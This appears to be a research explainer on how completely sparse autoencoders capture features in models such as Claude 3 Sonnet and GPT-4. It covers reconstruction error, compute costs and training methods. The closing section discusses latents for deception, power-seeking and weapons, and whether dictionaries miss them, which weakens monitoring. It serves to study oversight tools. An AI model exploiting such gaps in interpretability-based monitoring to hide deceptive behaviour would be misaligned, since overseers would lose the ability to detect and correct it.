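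Researchers often look for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find a direction that separates text about the concept from other text. A successful probe for a particular coffee shop wouldn't prove that the model has a separate feature for it, because the sum of the "coffee shop" and neighbourhood directions is also a direction that the probe could find. Better evidence would be a part of the activations that is specific to the shop and remains after subtracting the contributions of the more general features.

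The estimate from memorized information has the same problem, because it counts information stored in a model's parameters, and a fact can be stored there without having its own direction in the middle layer's activations. The rare facts about stars that OLMo-7B had learned but often did not represent in a nearly linear form may be an example.

Still, the Sonnet dictionaries give some support to Olah's view. They contained latents for many individual people, cities and landmarks that a model could in principle represent as combinations of other features. The frequency tests showed no sign of a threshold below which concepts no longer have their own direction in Sonnet, but a typical coffee shop is probably far rarer than the concepts those tests could cover.

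### What the reconstruction error contains

Missing features should also leave a trace that researchers can measure. If Sonnet has a direction for a coffee shop and the dictionary has no latent for it, part of that direction will be absent from the reconstruction whenever the shop comes up. One such feature is almost never active, but there may be a great many of them. If the $n$th most common feature is active on about $1/n$ of tokens, in line with the frequency results, then the features ranked between 11.7 million and 1.17 billion add up to

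$$\frac{1}{11.7\text{ million}} + \dots + \frac{1}{1.17\text{ billion}} \approx \ln 100 \approx 4.6$$

active features on an average token, compared with about 17 for the 11.7 million most common features. The missing ones could therefore make up a noticeable part of the activations.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this error in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two from Google's Gemma 2 family. It uses "dark matter" for everything in the activations that a dictionary fails to explain, while Olah meant only the rare features. It also tests whether the two are the same.

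Their method splits the reconstruction error into two parts. They took about 247,000 activations from a public text collection and used 150,000 of them to find the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that best predicts the error from the original activations:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The left side is the reconstruction error. $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ is the linear error, which a fixed matrix can predict, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remaining nonlinear error. The predictions were checked on the other 97,000 activations.

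A small example shows why missing features should appear in the linear part of the error. Suppose a model has three features with directions at right angles, and the dictionary has latents only for the first two. The error is the component along the third direction, and a matrix that keeps this component and discards the rest predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary instead has all three latents, but one stays off whenever its feature is weak, the error depends on whether the feature is above the latent's threshold, which a fixed matrix can't reproduce.

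The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. The share was smaller for larger dictionaries, as expected if they are missing fewer features. At the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents per token was held fixed. In several other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, though there were few dictionaries to compare.

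Engels and colleagues reasoned that any missing features a larger dictionary would pick up must be in the linear part of the error, because only that part shrank as dictionaries grew. When they extended the trends to very large dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain even with more latents.

They then checked whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. Starting from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, whose error was split almost evenly between the two, they trained one SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained and the second left 59%. The latents from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, judged by how well a language model could use an explanation of a latent to predict where it would activate.

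These differences are in the direction the researchers expected, but small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error with latents that were nearly as interpretable. The experiment therefore supports their more cautious claim, that the nonlinear part contains *fewer* unlearned features, better than the idea that it contains none.

The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with a reconstruction and then added back one part of the error, each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also tried choosing latents more carefully with gradient pursuit, a slower method that reselects the active latents for each token without changing their directions. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly reduced the nonlinear error.

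These results do not directly give a count of Sonnet's missing features, for several reasons. A fixed matrix predicts missing features fully only if they occupy a part of the activation space that the known features do not use. A billion features in a space of several thousand dimensions would have to overlap with the known ones, so some of their contribution would end up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix would then recover only part of the missing features.

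They tested how much this matters with artificial activations, built from the latents of a real dictionary so that they knew every feature. They hid some of the latents and added two kinds of noise, one imitating SAE errors and the other a dense signal, one spread across many directions. Their estimates of the noise had correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 with the true amounts. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. The part that should have stayed constant changed with the number of hidden features, even without noise. The split therefore relies on features being arranged somewhat like the latents that existing dictionaries have found, and nobody knows whether the rarest features are.

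The linear error can also have causes other than missing features. SAEs with an L1 penalty tend to make their latents too weak, because weaker latents lower the penalty. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the original activations, and a matrix could predict it perfectly even though no feature was missing. The reconstructions of the Gemma models were about 10% too short. Engels and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation for their results, because the predicted error mostly pointed in a different direction from the activations. But their dictionaries were of newer types that have less of this problem, while the Sonnet dictionaries used the L1 penalty. The Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Some of that is probably due to weak latents, but no one has published a similar split for Sonnet's error.

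Part of the error may even come from common signals. Engels and colleagues proposed that activations could contain a dense component alongside the sparse features, and suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens. They argue that these latents reflect real properties of the model, though other researchers had suspected they were accidents of training. An SAE trained to keep most latents off is poorly suited to a signal that is nearly always present, and having a hundred times as many latents for shops and streets would do little to capture it.

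## The compute needed to find every feature

Anthropic did not expect to close this gap by training ever larger dictionaries with the same method. Templeton and colleagues judged that finding every feature in all of Sonnet's layers would take much more compute than training the model. They added: "This won't be tenable: as a field, we must find significantly more efficient algorithms." In its public summary, Anthropic called finding a full set of features "cost-prohibitive" and wrote that the compute required would "vastly exceed" the compute used to train Sonnet.

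The paper gives no figure for either statement, but it describes how the compute needed to train an SAE grows, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Why the cost grows with the square of the dictionary

The compute depends mainly on the number of latents and the number of training steps, and is proportional to their product if nothing else changes. Each step processes a fixed number of tokens, and Anthropic used each token only once, so the number of steps also determines the amount of training text.

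A larger dictionary also needs more steps if, as the frequency results suggested, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of alive latents. Ten times the latents on ten times the text then costs a hundred times as much. If $C$ is compute, $N$ is the number of latents and $T$ is the number of training tokens, then

$$C \propto N \times T \quad\text{and}\quad T \propto N, \quad\text{so}\quad C \propto N^2$$

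Going from about 12 million alive latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so it would take 83², or about 7,000, times the compute.

This factor assumes that 65% of latents would still be dead, and an SAE uses compute on dead latents too. If better training kept them all alive, the new dictionary would need only 30 times as many latents in total as the 34M dictionary. It would still need 83 times as much text, so the factor would fall to about 2,500.

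### A worked example for a billion latents

Converting this factor into an amount of compute requires some guesses about Sonnet. If its residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, like that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that online commenters used for comparison, each latent has 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights. A billion latents would then have about 16 trillion weights.

A standard approximation, used for example in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of the six compute the network's output and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. An encoder weight and the matching decoder weight therefore take 12 operations per token. With a trillion tokens of text, the total for one layer is

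$$12 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{12} \approx 10^{26}\ \text{operations}$$

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens. The calculation also assumes that every latent is alive. If 65% were dead, finding every feature would take almost three times as much compute.

By the same approximation, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The SAE for a single layer would therefore need about 16 times as much compute as the model. It would train on a fifteenth as many tokens but have more than 230 times as many weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of what this SAE would need.

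The trillion tokens are the least certain part of the example, because nobody knows how often a concept has to appear in the training data for an SAE to learn it. Anthropic's default in April 2024 was 200,000 steps of up to 4,096 tokens each, for a total of up to about 820 million tokens. If the 34M run had used this default, a concept with a 50% chance of having a latent would have appeared about 70 times. The run's actual number of steps came from a separate analysis and may have been higher.

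At the other extreme, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) trained dictionaries of about a million latents on 16 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would have come up 16,000 times. The table applies these figures to a billion latents. Its last column assumes a separate SAE for each of 80 layers, the number in the Llama model.

| Appearances per concept | Training text | Operations for one layer | Multiple of the model's training compute, one layer | Multiple, 80 layers |
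|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 billion tokens | 7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion tokens | 10²⁶ | 16 | 1,250 |
| 16,000 | 16 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 250 | 20,000 |

In every row, finding every feature in all 80 layers would take far more compute than training the model, though finding those in a single layer could take about as much as training.

More efficient software could reduce these numbers by up to a factor of six. Only a few hundred latents are active at any token, so most of the calculations involve latents whose strength is zero. A program that skips them still has to run the encoder for every latent, but this takes only two of the 12 operations. With the full reduction, a single layer in the first row would need less than a fifth of the model's training compute, and all 80 layers would need about 15 times the model's training compute.

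Researchers might also not need a separate SAE for every layer, since each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers probably share many features. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. If generating the activations takes compute $A$ and training one SAE takes $T_{SAE}$, putting $L$ layers into $G$ groups reduces the total from $A + L\,T_{SAE}$ to $A + G\,T_{SAE}$.

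For a billion latents, $A$ hardly matters, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations to process a token, while the SAE takes about 98 trillion without the software savings. Putting 80 layers into ten groups would therefore cut the compute almost eightfold.

With the lowest data requirement, the full software saving and only ten groups, the total would still be nearly twice the model's training compute. Anthropic's claim about all layers therefore holds under a wide range of assumptions, although "vastly exceed" is accurate only under some of the less favourable ones. For the middle layer alone, the compute needed might be feasible if 70 appearances are enough. These figures all depend on the estimate of a billion features. With 100 million features, the compute needed would be a hundred times lower.

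### Why the lowest loss is not the best coverage

Templeton and colleagues also studied how best to divide a given amount of compute between more latents and more training steps. They trained many SAEs that differed in these two numbers but shared settings such as batch size, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. OpenAI studied similar scaling laws for its own SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

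The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each doubling of the budget reduced it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster, though Templeton and colleagues warned that this might change at larger budgets.

If latents grow faster than steps, the amount of training text per latent shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the best number of latents grows as $C^{0.55}$ and the best number of steps as $C^{0.45}$. Going from 12 million to a billion alive latents would then take about 3,100 times the compute, less than half of the quadratic estimate. But the training text would grow only 37-fold, while the rarest concepts the dictionary could cover would be 83 times rarer. Each of them would appear in the training text less than half as often as the rarest concepts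 the 34M SAE could learn appeared in its training text.

The plan with the lowest loss could therefore give the SAE too little text to learn the rare concepts the extra latents were meant to capture. Some of those latents might instead split common features more finely or die. This may have contributed to the high share of dead latents in the 34M dictionary, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

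Rare concepts also contribute little to the loss. Improving the direction of one existing latent that is active on one token in 1,000 can lower the average loss as much as adding a million latents for new concepts, each active on one token in a billion. This assumes the same reduction in loss per active token. Only the added latents would increase the number of concepts covered.

The loss can be a poor measure of how many concepts a dictionary covers. In some runs in Anthropic's April 2024 report, training half as many latents for twice as long used the same compute and changed both the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%. If the share of alive latents was also the same, the frequency results for Sonnet suggest that the smaller dictionary would miss many concepts that the larger one covers.

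The same report warned that the relationship between the loss and the usefulness of the latents "may break down at sufficient scale". Its scaling results came from a transformer with only four layers. The later analysis for Sonnet used the same kind of loss. To plan a training run that covers more features, researchers would need to compare compute budgets on a direct test of coverage, such as the share of London boroughs or chemical elements that have a latent. That would be harder than comparing losses, because someone has to interpret the latents from each run.

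### The cost of Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much compute to train the SAEs in Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B version. Most layers have separate SAEs for the outputs of the attention block, the MLP and the layer as a whole.

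Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that training its sparse autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. This comparison excludes the compute used to generate distillation labels, which are another model's predictions that Gemma 2 9B learned from.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Gemma Scope took somewhat more than a fifth of that, or 6 × 10²² operations. The single billion-latent SAE in the worked example would take roughly 1,500 times as much as Gemma Scope.

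Training SAEs for every layer of two models thus took a fraction of the compute used to train one model. The small size of the dictionaries explains the apparent conflict with Anthropic's claim. Most had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and only three layers in each of the two smaller models had a dictionary with about a million. All the Gemma Scope dictionaries together have a little over 30 million latents, about as many as Anthropic trained on one layer of Sonnet, and many of these latents probably represent the same concept at different points in the model.

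Gemma 2 9B has a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions, so by the same formula, training a million-latent dictionary on 16 billion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a billion latents, with text increased in proportion, would take about 900,000 times as much compute.

The result, for one location in the model, is more than 1,000 times the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. With a sixteenth as much text per latent, it would still be about 100 times as much. Nobody knows whether a model of this size has a billion features, although Amodei thought even a small model might.

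Saving activations for training also requires a lot of storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that a token of text takes up 2 bytes, while the model's activations for that token at one location take up about 8,000 bytes. The project therefore generated activations during training and discarded them after use.

Google DeepMind wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations, so it stored them instead of regenerating them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. In the worked example, storing activations for a trillion tokens at 2 bytes per number would take about 16 petabytes for one layer and 1.3 exabytes for all 80 layers.

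Google DeepMind's second Gemma Scope release covered the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives figures for storage and parameters but not for compute.

| Release | Models | Stored data | SAE parameters | Largest dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | hundreds of billions | about 1 million latents |
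| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes | about 110 petabytes | over 1 trillion | about 1 million latents |

The parameter count for the second release includes transcoders and other SAE variants. The stored data grew about fivefold, but the largest dictionaries stayed the same size. The extra resources went into more models, more kinds of dictionary and versions for chat models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

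McDougall and colleagues also trained dictionaries that span several layers. Templeton and colleagues had suspected that models spread many features across layers, in which case an SAE trained on a single layer may capture only part of a feature. A latent that covers several layers needs a decoder direction for each one, so the number of parameters and the basic amount of compute needed grow with the square of the number of layers.

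With software that skips inactive latents, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the parameter count still grew with the square of that number. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer, only for the two smallest models. For the other sizes, their multi-layer dictionaries covered four layers. Finding every feature in a large model may therefore take more resources than training the 80 separate SAEs in the worked example.

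### How much text a larger dictionary needs

The quadratic estimate assumes that training text must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, provide some evidence for this from much smaller dictionaries. They trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of different activations while holding the total amount of training constant. For example, one SAE might be trained on 1.28 billion different activations once each, and another on 20 million different activations 64 times each.

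The explained variance rose quickly with the number of different activations and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues placed the start of the plateau at the smallest number they tested that came within 0.5 percentage points of the best result. They tested only doublings, so they give the next larger number as an upper limit. These are the results for a total of 1.28 billion training tokens:

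| Latents | Different activations needed | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 72.0% |

The number of different activations needed doubled with each doubling of the dictionary, staying at about 1,250 to 2,500 per latent. The quadratic estimate assumes this proportional growth. At the same rate, a billion latents would need 1.25 to 2.5 trillion different activations, close to the trillion in the worked example. But this extends the trend by a factor of almost 8,000, and each result behind the trend comes from a single training run.

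Koriagin and colleagues propose storing only enough activations to reach the plateau and reusing them for the rest of training. This reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss of quality, but it would save almost no compute when training a very large dictionary. Reusing an activation avoids running the language model again, but the SAE still has to process the activation each time. In the worked example, running the language model accounts for less than 1% of the compute.

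Larger dictionaries also benefited less from repeated training text. In the equation the researchers fitted to their results, each doubling of the dictionary reduces the useful amount of repetition by about 31%. If this trend continued up to a billion latents, the useful amount would be about a hundredth of what it was at 128,000, so almost all the training text would have to be new.

An SAE with 16,000 latents reaches the plateau after 20 million activations, probably because it has no room for rarer concepts. Larger SAEs kept improving with more text, so the additional text contained more to learn. Reaching the plateau therefore does not mean that an SAE has seen enough text to learn rare concepts.

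An SAE cannot learn a concept that is missing from its stored activations, however many times it reuses them. Koriagin and colleagues give the chance that a concept is missing as $(1-p)^U$, where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the concept appears and $U$ is the number of different activations the SAE trains on. For a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens, the chance is 82% with 20 million activations and 20% with 160 million. The formula assumes that the activations are independent, but in real text a rare name often appears several times in one document and nowhere else, which makes it more likely to be missing than the formula predicts.

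These gaps would barely lower explained variance. Even if each concept this rare accounted for all the variance on the tokens where it appears, an SAE would have to miss about 500,000 of them for explained variance to fall by 0.5 percentage points. Koriagin and colleagues also tested the SAEs on several measures of interpretability, but did not test whether they had latents for particular rare concepts.

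Their fitted equation has a ceiling of 76% for explained variance, with 32 latents active on an average token. The dictionary with 128,000 latents had already reached 72%. If the equation holds for larger sizes, any number of additional latents could add only about four percentage points.

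## GPT-4: OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents

About two weeks after the Sonnet paper, OpenAI published a similar experiment on GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI's training method differed from Anthropic's in several ways, so comparing the two helps separate problems specific to one method from problems that any very large dictionary would have.

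The dictionary covers one point in GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. The researchers wanted a layer that had many features but had not yet specialised in predicting the next token. They gave GPT-4 passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledged that this may be too short to show its most interesting behaviour. A feature that depends on a detail from several pages earlier would never be active in such passages, so the SAE could not learn it.

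### Keeping only the k strongest latents

The L1 penalty that kept most of Sonnet's latents off has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature is present with strength $s$, and its latent has a direction of length 1, at right angles to those of the other active latents. If the latent's strength is $f$, its share of the loss is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f = s - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

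With $\lambda = 5$, the value used for Sonnet, the best strength for the latent is 2.5 below the feature's true strength. So a feature with strength 20 loses an eighth of its strength in the reconstruction, and a feature with strength 2 is missing from it.

OpenAI replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\right)$$

The encoder subtracts a learned constant $\mathbf{b}$ from the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how well each latent matches the result. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared reconstruction error, so the best strength for the latent in the example is $s$ itself. Researchers also choose the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it.

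To check that TopK had removed shrinkage, the researchers took trained SAEs, kept the same latents active on each token, and recalculated the latents' strengths to minimize error. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with an L1 penalty but showed no tendency to rise or fall in TopK SAEs. The recalculation closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so TopK must also have led to better directions or a better choice of active latents.

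A fixed $k$ gives a comma as many latents as a rare technical term, which the researchers called probably suboptimal. It could also hide latents that matter. In Anthropic's Kobe Bryant example, the influential Lakers latent ranked 70th. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$, a value OpenAI used in several experiments, would have set a latent at that rank to zero.

Anthropic tested TopK the same month and confirmed that it gave much lower error for the same number of active latents. In a blind test of 100 latents from different kinds of SAE, its researchers found no discernible difference in how clear or complex the latents' patterns were. They also pointed out that correcting shrinkage can greatly reduce the error without changing the latents' directions. The dictionary would then represent the same concepts with more accurate strengths but cover no new ones.

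The replication gave no sign that TopK shifts a dictionary towards rare concepts. A standard SAE averaging 38 active latents per token had 360 latents that were active on more than one token in 1,000, while a TopK SAE with only 20 active latents per token had 2,855.

### How OpenAI kept latents alive

Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead by the definition Anthropic used, compared with about 65% in Sonnet's largest dictionary. OpenAI's dictionary therefore had about 15 million alive latents, more than Anthropic's 11.7 million, despite being half the size.

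OpenAI used countermeasures to keep the share of dead latents low. Without any, up to 90% of latents died in a test with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small. OpenAI attributed most of the improvement to two changes. One was to start training with each latent's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that the latent initially responds to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

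The other change was an extra term in the loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents the training signal they otherwise lack. For each token, the training program picks the dead latents that best match the activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error $\mathbf{e}$ that the other latents left:

$$\text{loss} = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \alpha\,|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}|^2, \quad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

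Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error, and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. The term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the dictionary misses, and adds only about 10% to the compute.

TopK was probably not the reason so few latents died. The SAEs that OpenAI trained with an L1 penalty for comparison had about as few dead latents or fewer, although the published comparisons used much smaller dictionaries (32,768 and 131,072 latents, for example). Anthropic had adopted the matched starting weights by April 2024. If it used them for Sonnet, AuxK is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the two projects also differed in model, layer and amount of training.

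AuxK may work against very rare concepts. A working latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would count as dead nearly all the time, so AuxK could pull it towards more common errors. The researchers noted that one activation per 10 million tokens is "in some sense the minimum density" of a latent under this scheme, though the small $\alpha$ may allow rarer ones. A dictionary meant to include individual coffee shops would need a much longer wait before a latent counts as dead.

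### The lowest error for a budget and the lowest error for a size

OpenAI studied two ways of choosing how large a dictionary to train and for how long. The first, like Anthropic's scaling analysis, looks for the best result at each compute budget. For GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports the fit

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the share of the variance left unexplained and $C$ is the compute used for the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The error falls very slowly. At one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of about 24%. If OpenAI had spent as much on the SAE as on GPT-4 itself, the error would still have been about 15%, though this extrapolates far beyond the budgets in the experiment.

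The researchers called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. SAEs are meant to find good latents, and errors are not comparable between dictionaries of different sizes because the task is easier with a larger dictionary. With $k = 32$, the choice of which latents are active can carry about 426 bits of information in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The extra information can lower the error even if the added latents match nothing in the model.

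An infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction. It would then reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single latent, but reveal nothing about the model's structure.

The second approach is to fix the number of latents, $n$, and train until the error stops improving. This shows the best reconstruction the method can achieve at that size. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so total compute would grow as $n^{1.65}$, more slowly than the $n^2$ in the estimates for Sonnet. Going from 16 million to a billion latents would take about 920 times the compute instead of 3,900 times.

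The researchers warned that this growth rate must stop holding at some point. Going to a billion latents would increase the training text 15-fold, but with $k$ fixed, the average latent would be active on a share of tokens 63 times smaller, so it would get about a quarter as many training examples. The lower compute estimate therefore depends on training each latent on fewer examples. OpenAI also ran out of compute before its 16-million-latent SAE converged, so that dictionary was not the best possible for its size.

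The researchers fitted a second formula to the smaller dictionaries that did converge:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so adding latents cannot reduce the error below it. The table shows the errors the formula predicts.

| Latents | Error with *k* = 32 | Error with *k* = 128 |
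|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The floor surprised the researchers, because a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggested that part of the activations might have little or no structure for latents to capture. To see how the error would behave in that case, they trained SAEs on random noise. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with roughly 16% for activations from GPT-2 Small. A component of the error that shrinks this slowly would look almost constant over the dictionary sizes anyone can train.

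Engels and colleagues later found a similar pattern in open models, where the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed as dictionaries grew. But the level of the floor is uncertain. The formula for compute budgets gives 9%, about half the value in the table.

The required size of the dictionary also depends on the model. OpenAI trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on a series of models with the same architecture as GPT-4, ranging from about a millionth of its pretraining compute to GPT-4 itself. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. This suggests that dictionaries have to grow with models, but it does not show how many features a model has. If the larger models also had wider residual streams, 32 active latents would span a smaller share of their dimensions, which could explain part of the result.

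### GPT-4 running on the reconstruction

Reconstruction error matters most if it removes information the model uses. To measure this, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. The resulting predictions were about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

An older measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, the same dictionary preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance and looks almost complete, but setting the activations to zero damages the predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers therefore preferred the comparison with training compute.

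A model's performance is not proportional to its training compute, so the 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary lacked 90% of GPT-4's concepts. The figure also applies only to one late layer. In GPT-2 Small, replacing later layers generally hurt performance more than replacing earlier ones, so a dictionary for GPT-4's middle layer might have done better.

Missing rare features probably explain only some of the damage. The rest would come from signals that are common in the text but that the 16 million latents represented badly.

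### Rare features and OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI largely solved the problems of dead latents and shrinkage with its training method, but did not show that the dictionary covered rare concepts. Its closest test to Anthropic's search for boroughs and elements used 61 sets of labelled text. For each set, the researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. On GPT-4, the scores improved as the SAE trained, although it never saw the labels, and were better than those for individual numbers in the residual stream.

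The labels covered fairly common things, such as which language a passage was in, whether a person was an athlete, and whether the text contained the phrase "blood pressure". A dictionary could do well on all of them and still lack features for most London boroughs. The researchers acknowledged that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

If the relationship between frequency and dictionary size that Anthropic found in Sonnet also holds for GPT-4, a dictionary with 15 million alive latents would have an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 15 million tokens. That frequency is only slightly lower than the same threshold for Sonnet's largest dictionary. OpenAI published no test of this prediction.

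The number of alive latents also overstates how many concepts the dictionary captured. When the researchers looked at random examples of text that activated a latent, instead of only those that activated it most strongly, a large fraction of the examples did not fit a single clear concept, especially in GPT-4. They thought better methods, more latents and more training text might fix this.

In its public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model may need "billions or trillions of features". It gave no calculation, and said that reaching this scale would be challenging even with its improved methods. A billion latents is about 60 times the size of the GPT-4 dictionary, and a trillion is about 60,000 times. Even at the favourable growth rate of $n^{1.65}$, training a trillion latents to convergence would take about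 80 million times as much compute as training 16 million, which OpenAI had been unable to train to convergence.

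## Safety-relevant features: whether a dictionary contains the one that matters

A dictionary with no latents for coffee shops could still be useful for AI safety if it had latents for deception or for help with biological weapons. Paulo and Belrose recall that some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then check claims such as "the model will never lie." An incomplete list can't support a claim that broad, so its value for safety depends on which features are missing.

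Templeton and colleagues published a list of latents that might be relevant to safety, grouped under headings such as deception, power-seeking and weapons. The dictionaries were too large to go through one latent at a time, so the researchers wrote a prompt about a topic and looked at the latents it activated most. Often they used several prompts and kept only the latents that were active on all of them and inactive on unrelated ones. This method finds latents for topics the researchers thought of, but doesn't show how many important features have no latent.

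### Whether a label fits and whether the SAE finds the feature

Robert AIZI, who had trained SAEs with another team, raised this problem in June 2024 in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*. He distinguished two probabilities:

$$P(\text{label fits the text} \mid \text{latent is active}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{SAE finds the feature} \mid \text{feature is important})$$

Templeton and colleagues measured the probability that a label fits, which they call specificity. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted their labels very well, and weak ones less well.

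AIZI objected that most activations are weak. Judging by eye from Anthropic's chart, he estimated that when the Golden Gate Bridge latent was active, the text was clearly about the bridge less than 10% of the time, and that the median case had nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues were less concerned, because the strongest activations influence the model's behavior most.

Weak activations are still a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. AIZI gave the example of shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" latent is active, which would cause many false alarms. A higher threshold would prevent some of these but miss some real errors.

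His larger concern was whether an SAE finds the important features. The paper had not addressed this, but he thought its results gave ample evidence that current SAEs fail to find specific features of interest.

### AIZI's tally of 22 latents

To check whether SAEs find the same features consistently, AIZI took the 22 latents on the safety list that came from the 1M dictionary and looked for related entries from the 34M dictionary. He found one for seven of them, including latents for biological weapons and for making drugs. He found none for the other 15, which included latents for phishing, political revolution, spying and the steps in building a nuclear weapon.

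AIZI concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. Even if one feature in Claude could solve AI alignment completely, he wrote, finding it might depend on the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. SAEs might also be predisposed to miss it.

The tally is weak evidence for this, because the safety list names only about 70 latents from the 34M dictionary, or roughly one in 170,000 of its live latents. A latent could easily be in the dictionary without being on the list. A commenter made this objection and was 80% confident that, with access to Anthropic's tool for browsing latents, they could find counterparts in the 34M dictionary for at least some of the 1M dictionary's latents. AIZI accepted that the list might be incomplete, but wondered why it contained such well-matched pairs if Anthropic had checked latents at random. The targeted prompts are a likely explanation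 for the pairs, since a prompt about biological weapons would activate related latents in both dictionaries.

Five of the 15 unmatched latents come from the "situational awareness" group, which has no entries from the 34M dictionary. The researchers may not have searched the larger dictionary for that topic.

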